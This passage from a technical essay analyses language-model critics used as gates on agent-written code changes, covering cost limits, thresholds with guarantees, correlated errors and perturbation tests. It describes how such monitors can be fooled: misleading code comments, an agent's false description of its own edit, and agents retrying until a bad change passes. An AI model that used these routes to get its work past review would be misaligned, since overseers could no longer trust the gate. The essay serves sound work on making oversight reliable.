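In the example, dropping review of passed changes saves money with Critic B and loses money with Critic A, even though the codebase, reviewers and costs are the same. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, estimates that human review takes 10–15% of developers' working hours in large organisations, and argues that it already costs more than it is worth because coding agents catch so many defects. That may be true for some teams, but the example shows that it can't be true in general.

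The worse the reviewers are, the higher m is and the easier it is for a critic to qualify. The testers in Anthropic's experiment missed 86% of the dangerous commands. With m at 0.86, the limit rises to about 5.4%, and Critic A qualifies at a 5% base rate. Such a team might do better to improve its reviews than to abandon them. The relevant m is the share that reviewers miss among bad changes the critic has passed. It is probably higher than their overall miss rate, because bad edits that a critic passes often look harmless to people too.

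The most dangerous assumption is that C can be a single average. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 bad changes cost $500 each and the remaining one costs $1.5 million. The average is about $2,000, as before. If a team handles 10,000 changes a year and 5% are bad, it would apply about 25 bad ones with Critic B and have a 97.5% chance of avoiding the large loss that year. If it did avoid it, its records would show an average cost of $500, which would put the limit at 5%, and Critic A would also qualify. With Critic A, the team would apply 150 bad changes a year, and the chance of a $1.5 million loss would be about 14%.

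Bad changes that get past a critic may also be worse than average. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an automated gate on an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged none, while people reading the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a later batch, reviewers confirmed 85 problems, most of them serious, involving money, the state of the order or the agent's safeguards. In a set of 220 conversations, the language-model judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the developers had not connected its scores to the gate. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed check. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge could have done, but it shows that the team has to measure f for the whole gate, including the code that acts on the verdict.

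Even a correct average is a poor guide if one loss could ruin the company. If each bad change would cost $1.5 million, the rule gives a limit of 0.0017%. Showing that a critic was below that limit would take about 180,000 passed changes with none bad, so no realistic test could justify applying such changes unread. The team has to identify them by what they can damage and keep them out of the calculation.

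### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

A team that doesn't know how much harm each kind of error does may still want one number for comparing critics. One option is Youden's J, the good-pass rate minus the false-pass rate. It is 0 for a critic that passes good and bad changes equally often and 1 for a perfect critic. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good changes passed and the share of bad changes blocked, equals (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks critics in the same order as J.

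| | Youden's J | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65 | 82.5% |
| Critic B | 0.8875 − 0.05 = 0.84 | 91.9% |

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues that J is the right measure for choosing a judge and rejects kappa because it changes with the base rate. J ranks B above A at any base rate, but kappa reverses their order when the base rate falls from 20% to 5%.

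The argument concerns judges used to measure how often different models misbehave. If one model breaks a rule 10 percentage points more often than another, a judge with a J of 0.65 will on average show a gap of 6.5 points. A higher J therefore makes real differences easier to see. In 100,000 simulated choices between three judges, selecting by balanced accuracy found the best judge for ranking models in 75% of cases, compared with 67.5% when selecting by raw agreement. The simulation did not include kappa.

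A gate has a different purpose, so the critic with the higher J can be the wrong choice. A very cautious critic that passes 2% of bad changes and 50% of good ones would have a J of 0.48, well below A's 0.65. At a 5% base rate, however, its applied error rate would be 0.2%, and with the costs above it would save the team about $5,900 per 1,000 changes, while A loses $4,200.

*A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) explains why this happens. Choosing a threshold by J assumes a ratio between the costs of the two errors, and the base rate sets that ratio. When 5% of changes are bad, there are 19 good changes for each bad one, so choosing by J counts one wrongly passed change as equal to 19 wrongly blocked ones. In the worked example, a wrongly passed change costs the team $1,185 more than it saves, and a wrongly blocked one costs $15, so the true ratio is 79 to 1. J would have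 the right ratio only if 1.25% of changes were bad. Van Calster and colleagues likewise call using Youden's index to set a threshold "inconsistent with decision theory".

A critic with a higher J may still not be good enough. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 items, of which 200 are bad, and prefer the one with a balanced accuracy of 0.61 over the one with 0.60. As a gate, the preferred judge would pass 930 items, 150 of them bad. Its applied error rate would be 16%, only slightly better than the 20% from passing everything. They advise checking each error rate as well, since a judge with higher balanced accuracy can still do worse on the error that matters most. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) recommends deciding how harmful each possible error would be before adopting a judge.

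J is more useful for estimating a base rate from a critic's pass rate, because it is the denominator in that formula. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. An error of one percentage point in the measured pass rate shifts the estimated base rate by 1.2 points with Critic B, but by 10 points with a critic whose J is 0.10. A 10-point shift is too large for any calculation of how many bad changes the gate would apply.

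## Setting the threshold and sending uncertain changes to people

A verdict alone doesn't distinguish a change that Critic A nearly blocked from one it found faultless. If the critic also gives each change a score, the gate can treat the two differently. A three-way gate applies changes that score at or above an upper threshold, blocks those below a lower one, and sends the rest to a person.

Suppose Critic A scores each of the 400 test changes from 0 to 1, with higher scores for changes more likely to be good, and passes those at 0.50 or higher. Raising the upper threshold reduces both the number of changes applied and the share of them that are bad:

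| Upper threshold | Changes applied | Bad changes applied | Applied error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 328 (82%) | 24 | 7.3% |
| 0.70 | 296 (74%) | 12 | 4.1% |
| 0.90 | 244 (61%) | 4 | 1.6% |
| 0.95 | 161 (40%) | 1 | 0.6% |

Setting the lower threshold at 0.10 would save reviewers some work. Of the 72 changes that Critic A blocks, 34 score below 0.10, and only two of those are good, so the gate could return all 34 to the agent without human review. With an upper threshold of 0.90, people would review the 122 changes in between, and coverage would be 278 / 400, or about 70%. Bad changes make up 36% of the changes they would review, compared with 20% of all changes.

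A gate must withhold some changes when the share of bad changes exceeds the limit on errors, however good its score is. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives the minimum. If a share μ of changes are bad and the limit is α, the gate must withhold at least (μ − α) / (1 − α) of all changes. With 20% bad and a limit of 5%, the minimum is 15.8%, which a gate can reach only if every change it withholds is bad. Critic A's score does worse, withholding 26% at the 0.70 threshold.

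### Where a score can come from

The easiest way to get a score is to ask the critic how confident it is, as Meta's RADAR does when it requires at least 8 out of 10. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) calls the earlier evidence on these scores mixed, because models are often overconfident or give the same few round numbers. Small models are especially overconfident. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

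A common measure of a score is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. In *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo chose the better of two chatbot answers, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.55. Newer models can do much better. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about whether an AI agent had completed its task and then stated a probability. The AUROC was 0.93 for tasks on live websites and 0.79 for dialogues in which the agent used software tools.

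A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the probability of "pass" at the point where the verdict appears can also serve as a score. However, many commercial models don't reveal these probabilities. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) report in *VERDI* that these probabilities rise above 0.999 when a judge has to answer in a structured data format. In three Qwen models they tested, the probabilities tended to be higher for wrong verdicts than for right ones.

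Reasoning before the verdict causes a similar problem. In 279 responses from a judge that reasoned first, *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that the median probability of the verdict token was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. The written reasoning has already settled the verdict, so the token's probability carries almost no information about how uncertain the judge was. Gan and colleagues avoid this by switching off reasoning and requiring a one-word answer, which may make a critic less accurate on difficult code. Qi and colleagues keep the reasoning and score it instead, for instance by checking whether its individual findings support the final verdict. Their score had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.91 with GPT-4.1 mini, but only 0.66 to 0.80 with the newer GPT-5.4 mini.

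A team can also run the critic several times and use the share of passes as the score. This works with any model, but it can't reveal a mistake that the critic makes every time, and correlated votes add little information. *RoPoLL* (2026), a method for combining judges, gives the effective number of N judges as N / (1 + (N − 1)γ), where γ measures how strongly their failures are correlated. If the same formula holds for repeated runs of one critic, five votes with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent votes. In Gan and colleagues' test on live websites, ten votes from Claude Sonnet 5 gave an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.91 for the probability the same model stated after reasoning. The model voted without writing out its reasoning, which probably accounts for part of the gap.

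Repeated runs are more informative if the prompt varies. In a method called Simulated Annotators, Jung and colleagues showed the judge a different set of past human decisions on each of five runs and averaged the resulting probabilities. For GPT-4 Turbo on the chatbot answers, this raised the AUROC from 0.64 for a single run to 0.72. Examples with randomly assigned labels reached 0.71, so imitating people was not the main reason for the improvement there. On a dataset of summaries, however, real labels helped and random ones barely did. *SCOPE* (2026) instead varies the order of the two answers being compared. A critic of code changes could read the changed files in a different order on each run.

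The most elaborate option is a trained probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether its answer is right. This requires access to the model's internals and a large set of labelled examples, and a probe doesn't always beat token probabilities. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) compared three scores for deciding when to accept a model's verdicts on factual answers, allowing at most 10% of accepted verdicts to be wrong. On one question set, the judge could decide 63% of cases using token probabilities, 14% using a simple probe and 70% using a score from a fine-tuned version of the model. On a harder set, the figures were 4%, 2% and 44%, in the same order.

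### Why good calibration does not give a useful threshold

A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the changes scored 0.80 are good. Calibration alone does not make a score useful for gating. Of the 400 test changes, 80% are good, so a critic that scored every change 0.80 would be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate the good changes from the bad.

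Something close to this happened in a study of gating. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, had a model with 2 billion parameters answer 10,705 questions, of which it got 81% right. They then measured how many answers a gate could accept unread at several accuracy targets. These are four of the eight scores they compared:

| Source of the score | AUROC | Calibration error | Coverage at 90% accuracy | At 95% | At 97% |
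|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 0.88 | 0.22 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Token probability | 0.80 | 0.11 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Prompted judge | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The prompted judge and the stated confidence had the lowest calibration errors in the table but were almost useless for gating. The judge gave only 13 distinct scores across the 10,705 answers, which left few possible thresholds, and wrong answers were common even among the high scores.

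The Brier score, the average squared difference between a score and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), shows how this can happen. Allan Murphy split it into three parts in 1973:

Brier score = reliability error − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability error measures how poorly calibrated the scores are. Resolution, which a gate depends on, measures how far accuracy at each score differs from overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. Reliability error was 0.018 for the judge and 0.07 for the probe, while resolution was 0.029 for the judge and 0.064 for the probe. Choosing by calibration error alone would mean picking the judge, although the probe separates right from wrong answers far better.

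Poor calibration is also easier to repair than a poor ranking. Alves and Vermeersch fitted a curve to rescale the probe's scores, which cut its calibration error from 0.22 to 0.006 without changing the order of the answers. But rescaling can't improve a poor ranking. Gan and colleagues prove that it also doesn't change the coverage of a threshold chosen by their method. A team comparing scores should therefore check how many changes each score would let the gate decide at the team's error limit.

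The study provides little evidence of how well a strong critic of code would do. The judge was a small model grading its own answers, and 98.5% of the questions came from SQuAD, a reading test in which the answer is a phrase in a supplied passage. Alves and Vermeersch didn't test repeated votes. They also work for a consultancy that sells AI services. The probe was trained on about 75,000 graded answers, far more than most teams could label. On six other question sets, its coverage at 95% accuracy fell to 20.7%, even with a new threshold chosen on those questions.

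Their results also show that it is risky to trust a threshold just because it worked on the sample used to choose it. For one score based only on the text of the questions and answers, they chose a threshold that gave 97% accuracy among accepted answers. On held-out answers, accuracy was 94.2%, so the error rate was 5.8%, nearly twice the intended 3%.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

For changes where a mistake costs $500 instead of $2,000, the cost rule would set the limit on Critic A's applied error rate at 5%. The 0.70 threshold looks good enough, with a measured rate of 4.1%, but the true rate could easily be higher. A team can choose more safely in four steps:

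1. Before looking at the labels, fix the critic, its prompt, the score and a short list of candidate thresholds.
2. At each threshold, count the test changes the gate would apply and how many of them are bad, and compute the exact upper bound on the applied error rate.
3. Correct the bounds for having tried several thresholds. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the accepted 5% risk of a false result by the number of thresholds. With four thresholds, each bound then needs 98.75% confidence.
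4. Of the thresholds with a corrected bound below the limit, keep the one with the most coverage.

| Upper threshold | Measured error rate | Upper bound, one threshold tried | Upper bound, corrected for four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 1.6% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| 0.70 | 4.1% | 6.5% | 7.4% |
| 0.50 | 7.3% | 10.1% | 11.2% |

The team would choose a threshold of 0.90 and apply 61% of changes, rather than the 74% it would apply if it relied on the measured rates. If each mistake cost $2,000, the limit would be 1.25% and none of the four thresholds would qualify. Even a single threshold fixed in advance would need 239 applied changes, none of them bad, to qualify.

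The correction is needed because each extra threshold tested is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck. If a team ran 40 independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false success, the chance of at least one false success would be 87%. Real thresholds overlap heavily, so the true risk is much lower and the Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary. With 40 candidates, Critic A's bound at 0.90 would rise to 5.8%, and that threshold would fail.

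Correcting for a search over many threshold combinations can greatly reduce coverage. Badshah and colleagues used two thresholds, one for each stage of judging, and tried every pair of scores that occurred in their sample. On one question set with a 20% error limit, correcting for all those pairs cut coverage from 74% to 30%. They left the correction out of their main results. Average error rates in their tests still stayed within the limits, but without the correction, the proof applies only to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance.

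*Trust or Escalate* avoids most of this loss by testing thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to most lenient, and stopping at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5%. In the example, thresholds of 0.95 and 0.90 pass, with bounds of 2.9% and 3.7%, and 0.70 fails, so the team keeps 0.90.

This is safe because the procedure stops at the first threshold that fails its test. Suppose 0.70 is the first threshold in the order with a true error rate above the limit. The team can end up with 0.70 or anything more lenient only if 0.70 passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The order has to start at a threshold with enough changes above it. If it started at one with only 40, the upper bound on the error rate would be 7.2% even if none of those changes were bad, so the procedure would stop there and certify nothing. Kotte scans 200 evenly spaced thresholds in the same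 way, but skips any with fewer than 20 examples above it.

Jung and colleagues tested their method on pairs of summaries, using 500 labelled pairs to choose the threshold. They wanted the judge to agree with the majority of human labellers at least 90% of the time on the pairs it decided, and accepted a 10% risk of missing that target. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the method met the target in 90.8% of runs and decided 55.7% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo, with a threshold chosen from measured agreement alone, decided 57.7% of pairs but met the target in only 47.5% of runs. The comparison isn't exact, because their method also used two cheaper judges, but it suggests that a guarantee can reduce the share of pairs decided only slightly.

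### What the guarantee covers

For a gate, the equivalent guarantee is that, in at least 95% of the labelled samples a team might draw, the procedure will not choose a threshold whose true error rate among applied changes is above the limit. This guarantee covers only the average error rate over all applied changes, so the rate within a particular group of changes can still exceed the limit.

The guarantee also assumes that the labelled changes are independent draws from the same source as the changes the gate will handle, so it no longer holds if the mix of changes shifts. The critic must also stay the same, and Badshah and colleagues require a new calibration whenever the task, the judge or the model being judged changes. Because the labels serve as the truth, a threshold can satisfy the guarantee even when the gate applies changes that the labellers wrongly called good.

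*Trust or Escalate* counts every disagreement with the labellers as an error, whichever answer the judge preferred. A gate needs a separate bound on the error rate among the changes it applies, because otherwise many correct blocks could offset too many wrong passes. The same four steps work for the lower threshold, where the errors are good changes that were blocked.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, argue that the guarantee also requires errors to fall as confidence rises, and show that this relation weakens when a judge chooses among 5, 10 or 20 answers. But the argument above doesn't need that relation when the procedure follows a fixed order and stops at the first failure, and Kotte makes the same point. With a badly ordered score, the procedure may still stop early and leave most changes to people. This should be less of a problem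 for a critic with only two verdicts than for a judge choosing among 20 answers.

### A second check before human review

Some uncertain changes can go to a stronger model before they go to a person. Jung and colleagues start with a cheap judge model and pass only its uncertain cases to a stronger one. They set each judge's threshold using the cases that earlier judges left undecided, and split the accepted risk between the judges. With a target of 80% agreement on chatbot answers, the judges decided 77.6% of cases at about a fifth of the cost of using GPT-4 for everything.

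Badshah and colleagues use the same judge twice, adding web search results the second time. On multi-step factual questions, with a 20% error limit, coverage rose from 5% to 74%. Most of the gain came from the different prompt used the second time, which raised coverage to 57% even with the space for evidence left empty. This suggests that the retrieved evidence, which they credit for the gain, had a more modest effect. Asking the judge whether its first verdict was correct raised coverage to only 7%.

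For the invoice edit, the critic could be given the code that reads the accounts and the rule about dropped records in the second check. Each extra stage adds another threshold, which the team has to include in its correction, and gives the critic another chance to pass a bad change. The second check is worth having only if it resolves enough cases to justify the extra threshold and the added risk.

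### Why changes from one template fail together

The exact bound assumes that changes are independent, but near-copies are not. If an agent asked to stop crashes in ten services adds the same three lines to each, the edit is probably wrong in all ten or in none, and a critic will probably give all ten the same verdict. The team therefore learns little more from labeling all ten than from labeling one.

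The design effect, a standard correction in survey statistics, measures how much information is lost. For groups of m changes in which the outcomes of any two have a correlation of ρ, it is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If the 400 test changes came in groups of 10 with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the 400 changes would carry about as much information as 400 / 5.5 = 73 independent ones. Standard errors would be 2.3 times as large. If whole groups scored above 0.90 together, Critic A's upper bound at that threshold would rise from 3.7% to roughly 9%, which is over the 5% limit.

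Gan and colleagues found even stronger effects in records of AI agents making many attempts at the same tasks. In six of their seven datasets, correlations between the outcomes of attempts at the same task ranged from 0.25 to 0.81. In one dataset, 520 attempts at 13 tasks in a computer terminal provided only about as much information as 30 independent attempts.

They then tested the effect of ignoring this. Their judge estimated the probability that each attempt had succeeded, and a gate could automatically reject low-scoring attempts as failures or release high-scoring ones as successes. The naive method treated all attempts as independent, computed exact bounds, and corrected for 40 thresholds. On a dataset of 512 attempts at 32 simple web tasks, with an error budget of 20%, it certified automatic rejection of 98% of attempts. When the researchers resampled whole tasks, the error rate exceeded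 the budget in 17.5% of resamples, although the method was supposed to limit that risk to 5%.

We can learn little about the judge from the 98%. Only 16% of these attempts had succeeded, so rejecting all of them unread would have been wrong 16% of the time, which is already within the budget. With only 32 tasks, a resample containing a few more easy ones could push the success rate above 20%.

The failure also occurred only on this dataset. On the others, the naive method exceeded its error limit in at most 3.2% of resamples, and it stayed within the intended risk in every simulation where the researchers knew the true error rate. Resampling shows how much the error rate could vary between batches of 32 tasks, not whether the long-run rate is over the limit. Both matter to a team that has to deal with the errors in its next batch.

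### How much a task-level bootstrap could certify

Gan and colleagues' solution, TaskBoot, applies the bootstrap to whole tasks. It starts with 40 thresholds fixed in advance. For each threshold, it repeatedly resamples the tasks, keeping all attempts at each task together, and computes the error rate among the automatic decisions each time. It then takes the 99.875th percentile of these error rates, which corrects for testing 40 thresholds. A threshold qualifies if this value is within the error budget, and TaskBoot selects the qualifying threshold with the most coverage. For code changes, the "task" would be the template or the original request.

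In simulations with at least 20 tasks, the true error rate of thresholds chosen this way exceeded the budget in at most 1% of trials. Stricter methods with an exact guarantee for grouped data could not certify any threshold on any of the seven real datasets. TaskBoot's guarantee is only approximate, and it improves as the number of tasks grows.

A bootstrap also can't account for errors that don't appear in the sample, so a threshold with no observed errors qualifies no matter how few tasks support it. This may be why TaskBoot certified 62% of a dataset with only 21 attempts at seven tasks, a result the researchers disregard. A team could guard against this by also requiring a threshold to pass the ordinary exact bound.

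With a small judge that they had trained for the purpose, and an error budget of 10%, the researchers certified these shares of attempts for automatic rejection:

| Dataset | Tasks | Attempts that succeeded | Certified for automatic rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues with software tools | 84 | 48% | 29.7% |
| Live websites | 68 | 26% | 58.5% |
| Simple web tasks, weaker agents | 32 | 16% | 83.6% |
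| Simple web tasks, stronger agents | 32 | 26% | 75.8% |
| Code repair | 382 | 45% | 0% |

The two remaining datasets had 13 and 7 tasks, too few to support a result. Larger commercial models were inconsistent across datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated probabilities were enough to certify 70.4% of the attempts on live websites but none of the tool dialogues.

Code repair is the closest of these to a gate for code changes, and it had by far the most tasks. It was difficult to judge because hidden tests decided whether each repair was correct, and the judge saw only the agent's work. The judge's AUROC was 0.53 before training, barely better than chance, and 0.65 at best afterwards. A critic in this position needs more information, such as test results or the rules that the change must follow, because better statistics can't make up for what it doesn't see.

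All the percentages in the table are for automatic rejection, which for a gate means blocking changes without human review. Auto-applying a change corresponds to releasing an attempt as a success, and the results for release were much weaker. With an error budget of 10%, the researchers could not certify any releases on any dataset. Raising the budget to 20% let them certify 27% of the tool dialogues for release, but no attempts in the other datasets.

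Automatic release was not feasible in these datasets partly because their failure rates were high. In the tool dialogues, 52% of attempts failed, so by Kotte's formula even a perfect judge would have to withhold 47% of all attempts to meet a 10% budget. On a codebase where 5% of changes are bad, a perfect critic would have to withhold only 3.8% of changes to meet the 1.25% limit. Automatic application may therefore be feasible there, but a team would have to show this on its own changes. The 239 applied changes with none bad would also each have to come from a different template, or the team would need more than 239.

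## Testing for failures that the labelled sample misses

Critic A's false-pass rate of 30% is an average over 80 bad changes. A critic with that average might miss 30% of every kind of fault, or it might catch nearly every fault visible in the changed lines and miss most of those that depend on code elsewhere. In the second case, the false-pass rate can rise sharply when the mix of changes shifts, even if the critic's model and prompt stay the same. A sample of 400 also contains few examples of any rare fault, and it can't show how agents and engineers will behave once the critic's verdicts matter to them. A team needs separate tests for these weaknesses.

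### Bugs from a project's own history

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested language-model reviewers on bugs that people had already found and fixed. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects, and they collected 800 more from two large proprietary codebases at one company. To find bugs caught before merging, they searched old review discussions for comments that pointed out a bug which the author then fixed. To find bugs caught after merging, they used the SZZ method to trace each fix back to an earlier change, then had a language model check that this change had caused the bug. They inspected 40 of the bugs by hand, and 37 were real defects that a reviewer could have found.

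Each reviewer received the change, its description and a copy of the project from that time, but no hint that there was a bug. It ranked its comments by severity. A panel of three judge models then decided by majority vote whether any comment matched the known bug.

| Reviewer | Comments counted | Bugs people found before merging | Bugs people found after merging | All bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
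| Claude Opus 4.6 | First five | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | First five | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | First only | 45.4% | 27.0% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | First only | 48.3% | 36.2% | 42.3% |

Claude Opus 5 was the best reviewer, catching 71.9% of bugs within five comments, up from 47.7% for the model of five months earlier. But it also wrote about six comments per review, compared with about two for Opus 4.6. If only the first comment counts, the gain shrinks from 24 percentage points to 6. A gate that blocked every change the reviewer commented on would block almost everything. Every change in the benchmark contains a known bug, so the results don't measure how many good changes such a gate would block.

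Model reviewers did worse on the bugs found after merging, which human reviewers had missed. Human reviewers had missed half of all the bugs in the benchmark, but about 64% of the bugs that Opus 5 missed. A team using the cost rule should therefore set m higher than its human reviewers' overall miss rate.

Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on the proprietary code. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Adjusting for this difference explained a fifth of the gap. The models may also have seen some of the open-source projects in training, which would make the public results too optimistic. A team with private code should expect worse results than the public ones until it has run the same test on its own history.

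### The changes that were hardest to review

Yang and colleagues also estimated how each feature of a change affected the odds that reviewers would catch its bug, holding the other features constant. Bugs were harder to catch in large changes and in changes that mixed source code with tests or configuration. The odds were about half as high for bug fixes as for new features, perhaps because reviewers checked whether the fix worked and overlooked what it broke. The odds were 2.6 times as high for bugs visible in the changed lines as for other bugs. Severe bugs were easier to catch than minor ones, and usability bugs were harder to catch than functional ones. The invoice edit belongs to two of the harder groups because it is a bug fix and its fault depends on what the rest of the system expects, which the changed lines don't show.

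The stronger models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Across all the models tested, only 8% of steps involved running code. Letting the critic run the change may therefore help more than just giving it more context.

A team can look for the same pattern by splitting its labelled changes into groups. Suppose Critic A's 80 bad changes divide like this:

| Where the fault shows | Bad changes | Passed by Critic A | False-pass rate |
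|---|---|---|---|
| In the changed lines | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Only with other code or knowledge | 30 | 19 | 63% |
| All | 80 | 24 | 30% |

If only 22.8% of faults were visible in the changed lines, as in the proprietary codebases, the overall false-pass rate would be 51%. With 20% of changes bad, the error rate among applied changes would then rise from 7.3% to about 12%. The 63% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 30 changes, which gives a 95% interval of about 44% to 80%. The team can enlarge groups that are too small by adding bugs traced from its own history.

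### Small edits that should change the verdict

A perturbation test makes a small, controlled edit to an item and checks whether the verdict changes as it should. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues, 2026) used one to check a medical judge. A language model played patients describing their medical history to a chatbot that recommends antidepressants, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether each statement matched the patient's record. Nearly all the statements matched, so a judge that called every one accurate would have scored very well.

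The researchers therefore replaced 292 of the 1,786 medical concepts in the test with similar terms that meant something different, such as "prehypertension" for "hypertension". To find each replacement, they searched medical vocabularies for the 20 closest terms and removed any that were just broader or narrower versions of the original.

The judge's kappa with the human labels was 0.78 on all the concepts and 0.24 on the altered ones. Li and colleagues report the 0.78 as the result for unaltered concepts, but it includes the 292 altered ones. Part of the fall is due to the kappa paradox. Kappa tends to be lower when most items have the same label, and most of the altered statements were inaccurate. But the paper's other scores imply that raw agreement was about 78% on the altered concepts, against 93% overall, so the rate of disagreement roughly tripled. People also found the altered concepts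 hard, and kappa between the two human annotators fell from 0.73 to 0.30.

For a code critic, the team can take good changes that the critic passes and add one fault to each, such as by removing a log entry or changing "at least" to "more than" in a payment limit. The team should then report the share of altered changes that the critic blocks. Kappa is useless on the altered changes alone, because they are all labelled "bad" and kappa is then zero whether the critic blocks 10% of them or 90%.

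### Comments and descriptions that mislead the critic

Other edits should not change the critic's verdict. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took 2,000 short programs in five languages, half of them correct, and edited them without changing what the code did. When they added the comment "correct code" to faulty Java programs, the share that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly accepted rose from 15% to 35%. A comment that misdescribed the task cut GPT-4o's accuracy on correct Java programs by 26.7 percentage points. Asking the models to write test cases before judging did not solve the problem.

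Those models date from 2024, and newer ones are much better at ordinary review. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* cites a test of twelve current models on hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, though they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. Effects measured on older models therefore need to be measured again on current ones.

But current models can still accept a false description. In a CRBugBench task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model judged a faulty condition correct because a code comment and the description of the change both described the intended behaviour. In another task, from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 checked the rest of the file against the faulty line.

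Suppose the agent describes its invoice edit as "skips invoices without a currency code and logs them for follow-up". The code logs nothing, but a critic that relied on the description would judge that the edit followed the company's rule. The team can test for this by submitting the same code with an accurate description, a false one and none. If it adds false descriptions to 59 independent bad changes that the critic had blocked, and none passes, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such changes would pass. If some do pass, the team should rerun the unaltered changes to see how many verdicts change without the false descriptions.

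Leaving out the agent's description, as Anthropic does, removes much of the risk. But code comments are part of the change, so the critic will still read them unless the team removes them from the critic's copy.

### Errors that the critic shares with the agent

A critic may overlook the agent's mistakes because it tends to make the same ones. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that when two checkers' errors are strongly correlated, the chance that both miss a fault is close to the chance that one checker alone misses it. Two critics that each pass 30% of bad changes will both pass 9% of them if their errors are independent, and 30% if their errors are identical. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models that share a developer or a base architecture have more correlated errors. The correlation is also higher among more accurate models, so choosing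 a critic from another company may help less as models improve.

The direct evidence on reviewing code is suggestive but doesn't isolate this effect. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write scientific code. Two models then read each program eight times, and a model blocked a program if it objected in any reading. A model from OpenAI blocked 72.8% of the faulty programs and 36.0% of the correct ones. Haiku, checking its own work, blocked 25.9% and 18.0%. Youden's J, the first rate minus the second, is 0.37 for the OpenAI model and 0.08 for Haiku, so the OpenAI model was better at telling faulty programs from correct ones, not just stricter. But Haiku is a small model, and it might have done as badly on another model's code.

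Another of Dong's experiments, on general-purpose code, shows that the rule for blocking can change which critic flags more faulty programs. A stronger Claude model blocked only 3.6% of Haiku's faulty programs, compared with 30.0% for the OpenAI model. When Dong counted every criticism instead of only those marked as blocking, the Claude model flagged 59.1% and the OpenAI model 34.5%. The Claude model had apparently detected many problems without rating them serious enough to block, although it also criticised 34.0% of the correct programs.

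Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain could come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer. Because the errors were planted, the experiment can't show whether Opus 4.6 overlooks its own mistakes.

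A team can separate shared errors from differences in ability by testing two critics on bad changes from two agents. Suppose X and Y are model families, and the false-pass rates are:

| | Bad changes by agent X | Bad changes by agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Critic X | 30% | 20% |
| Critic Y | 15% | 25% |

Each critic does worse than the other on changes from its own model family, which suggests that it shares errors with the models that wrote them. If Critic Y had the lower rate in both columns by a similar margin, it would simply be the better critic.

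### Retrying until the critic passes

The analysis so far covers only one verdict per change. In practice, an agent whose change is blocked can try again, and each attempt gives the critic another chance to make a mistake.

Suppose an agent always produces a good change on 70% of tasks and always a bad one on the other 30%. The critic passes 90% of good changes and 10% of bad ones, independently at each try. After one try, the critic has passed good changes on 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of tasks and bad changes on 0.3 × 0.1 = 3%, so the applied error rate is 3 / 66 = 4.5%.

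With up to five tries, the chance that a bad change eventually passes is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%. Nearly every good change also passes, but most of those pass on the first try.

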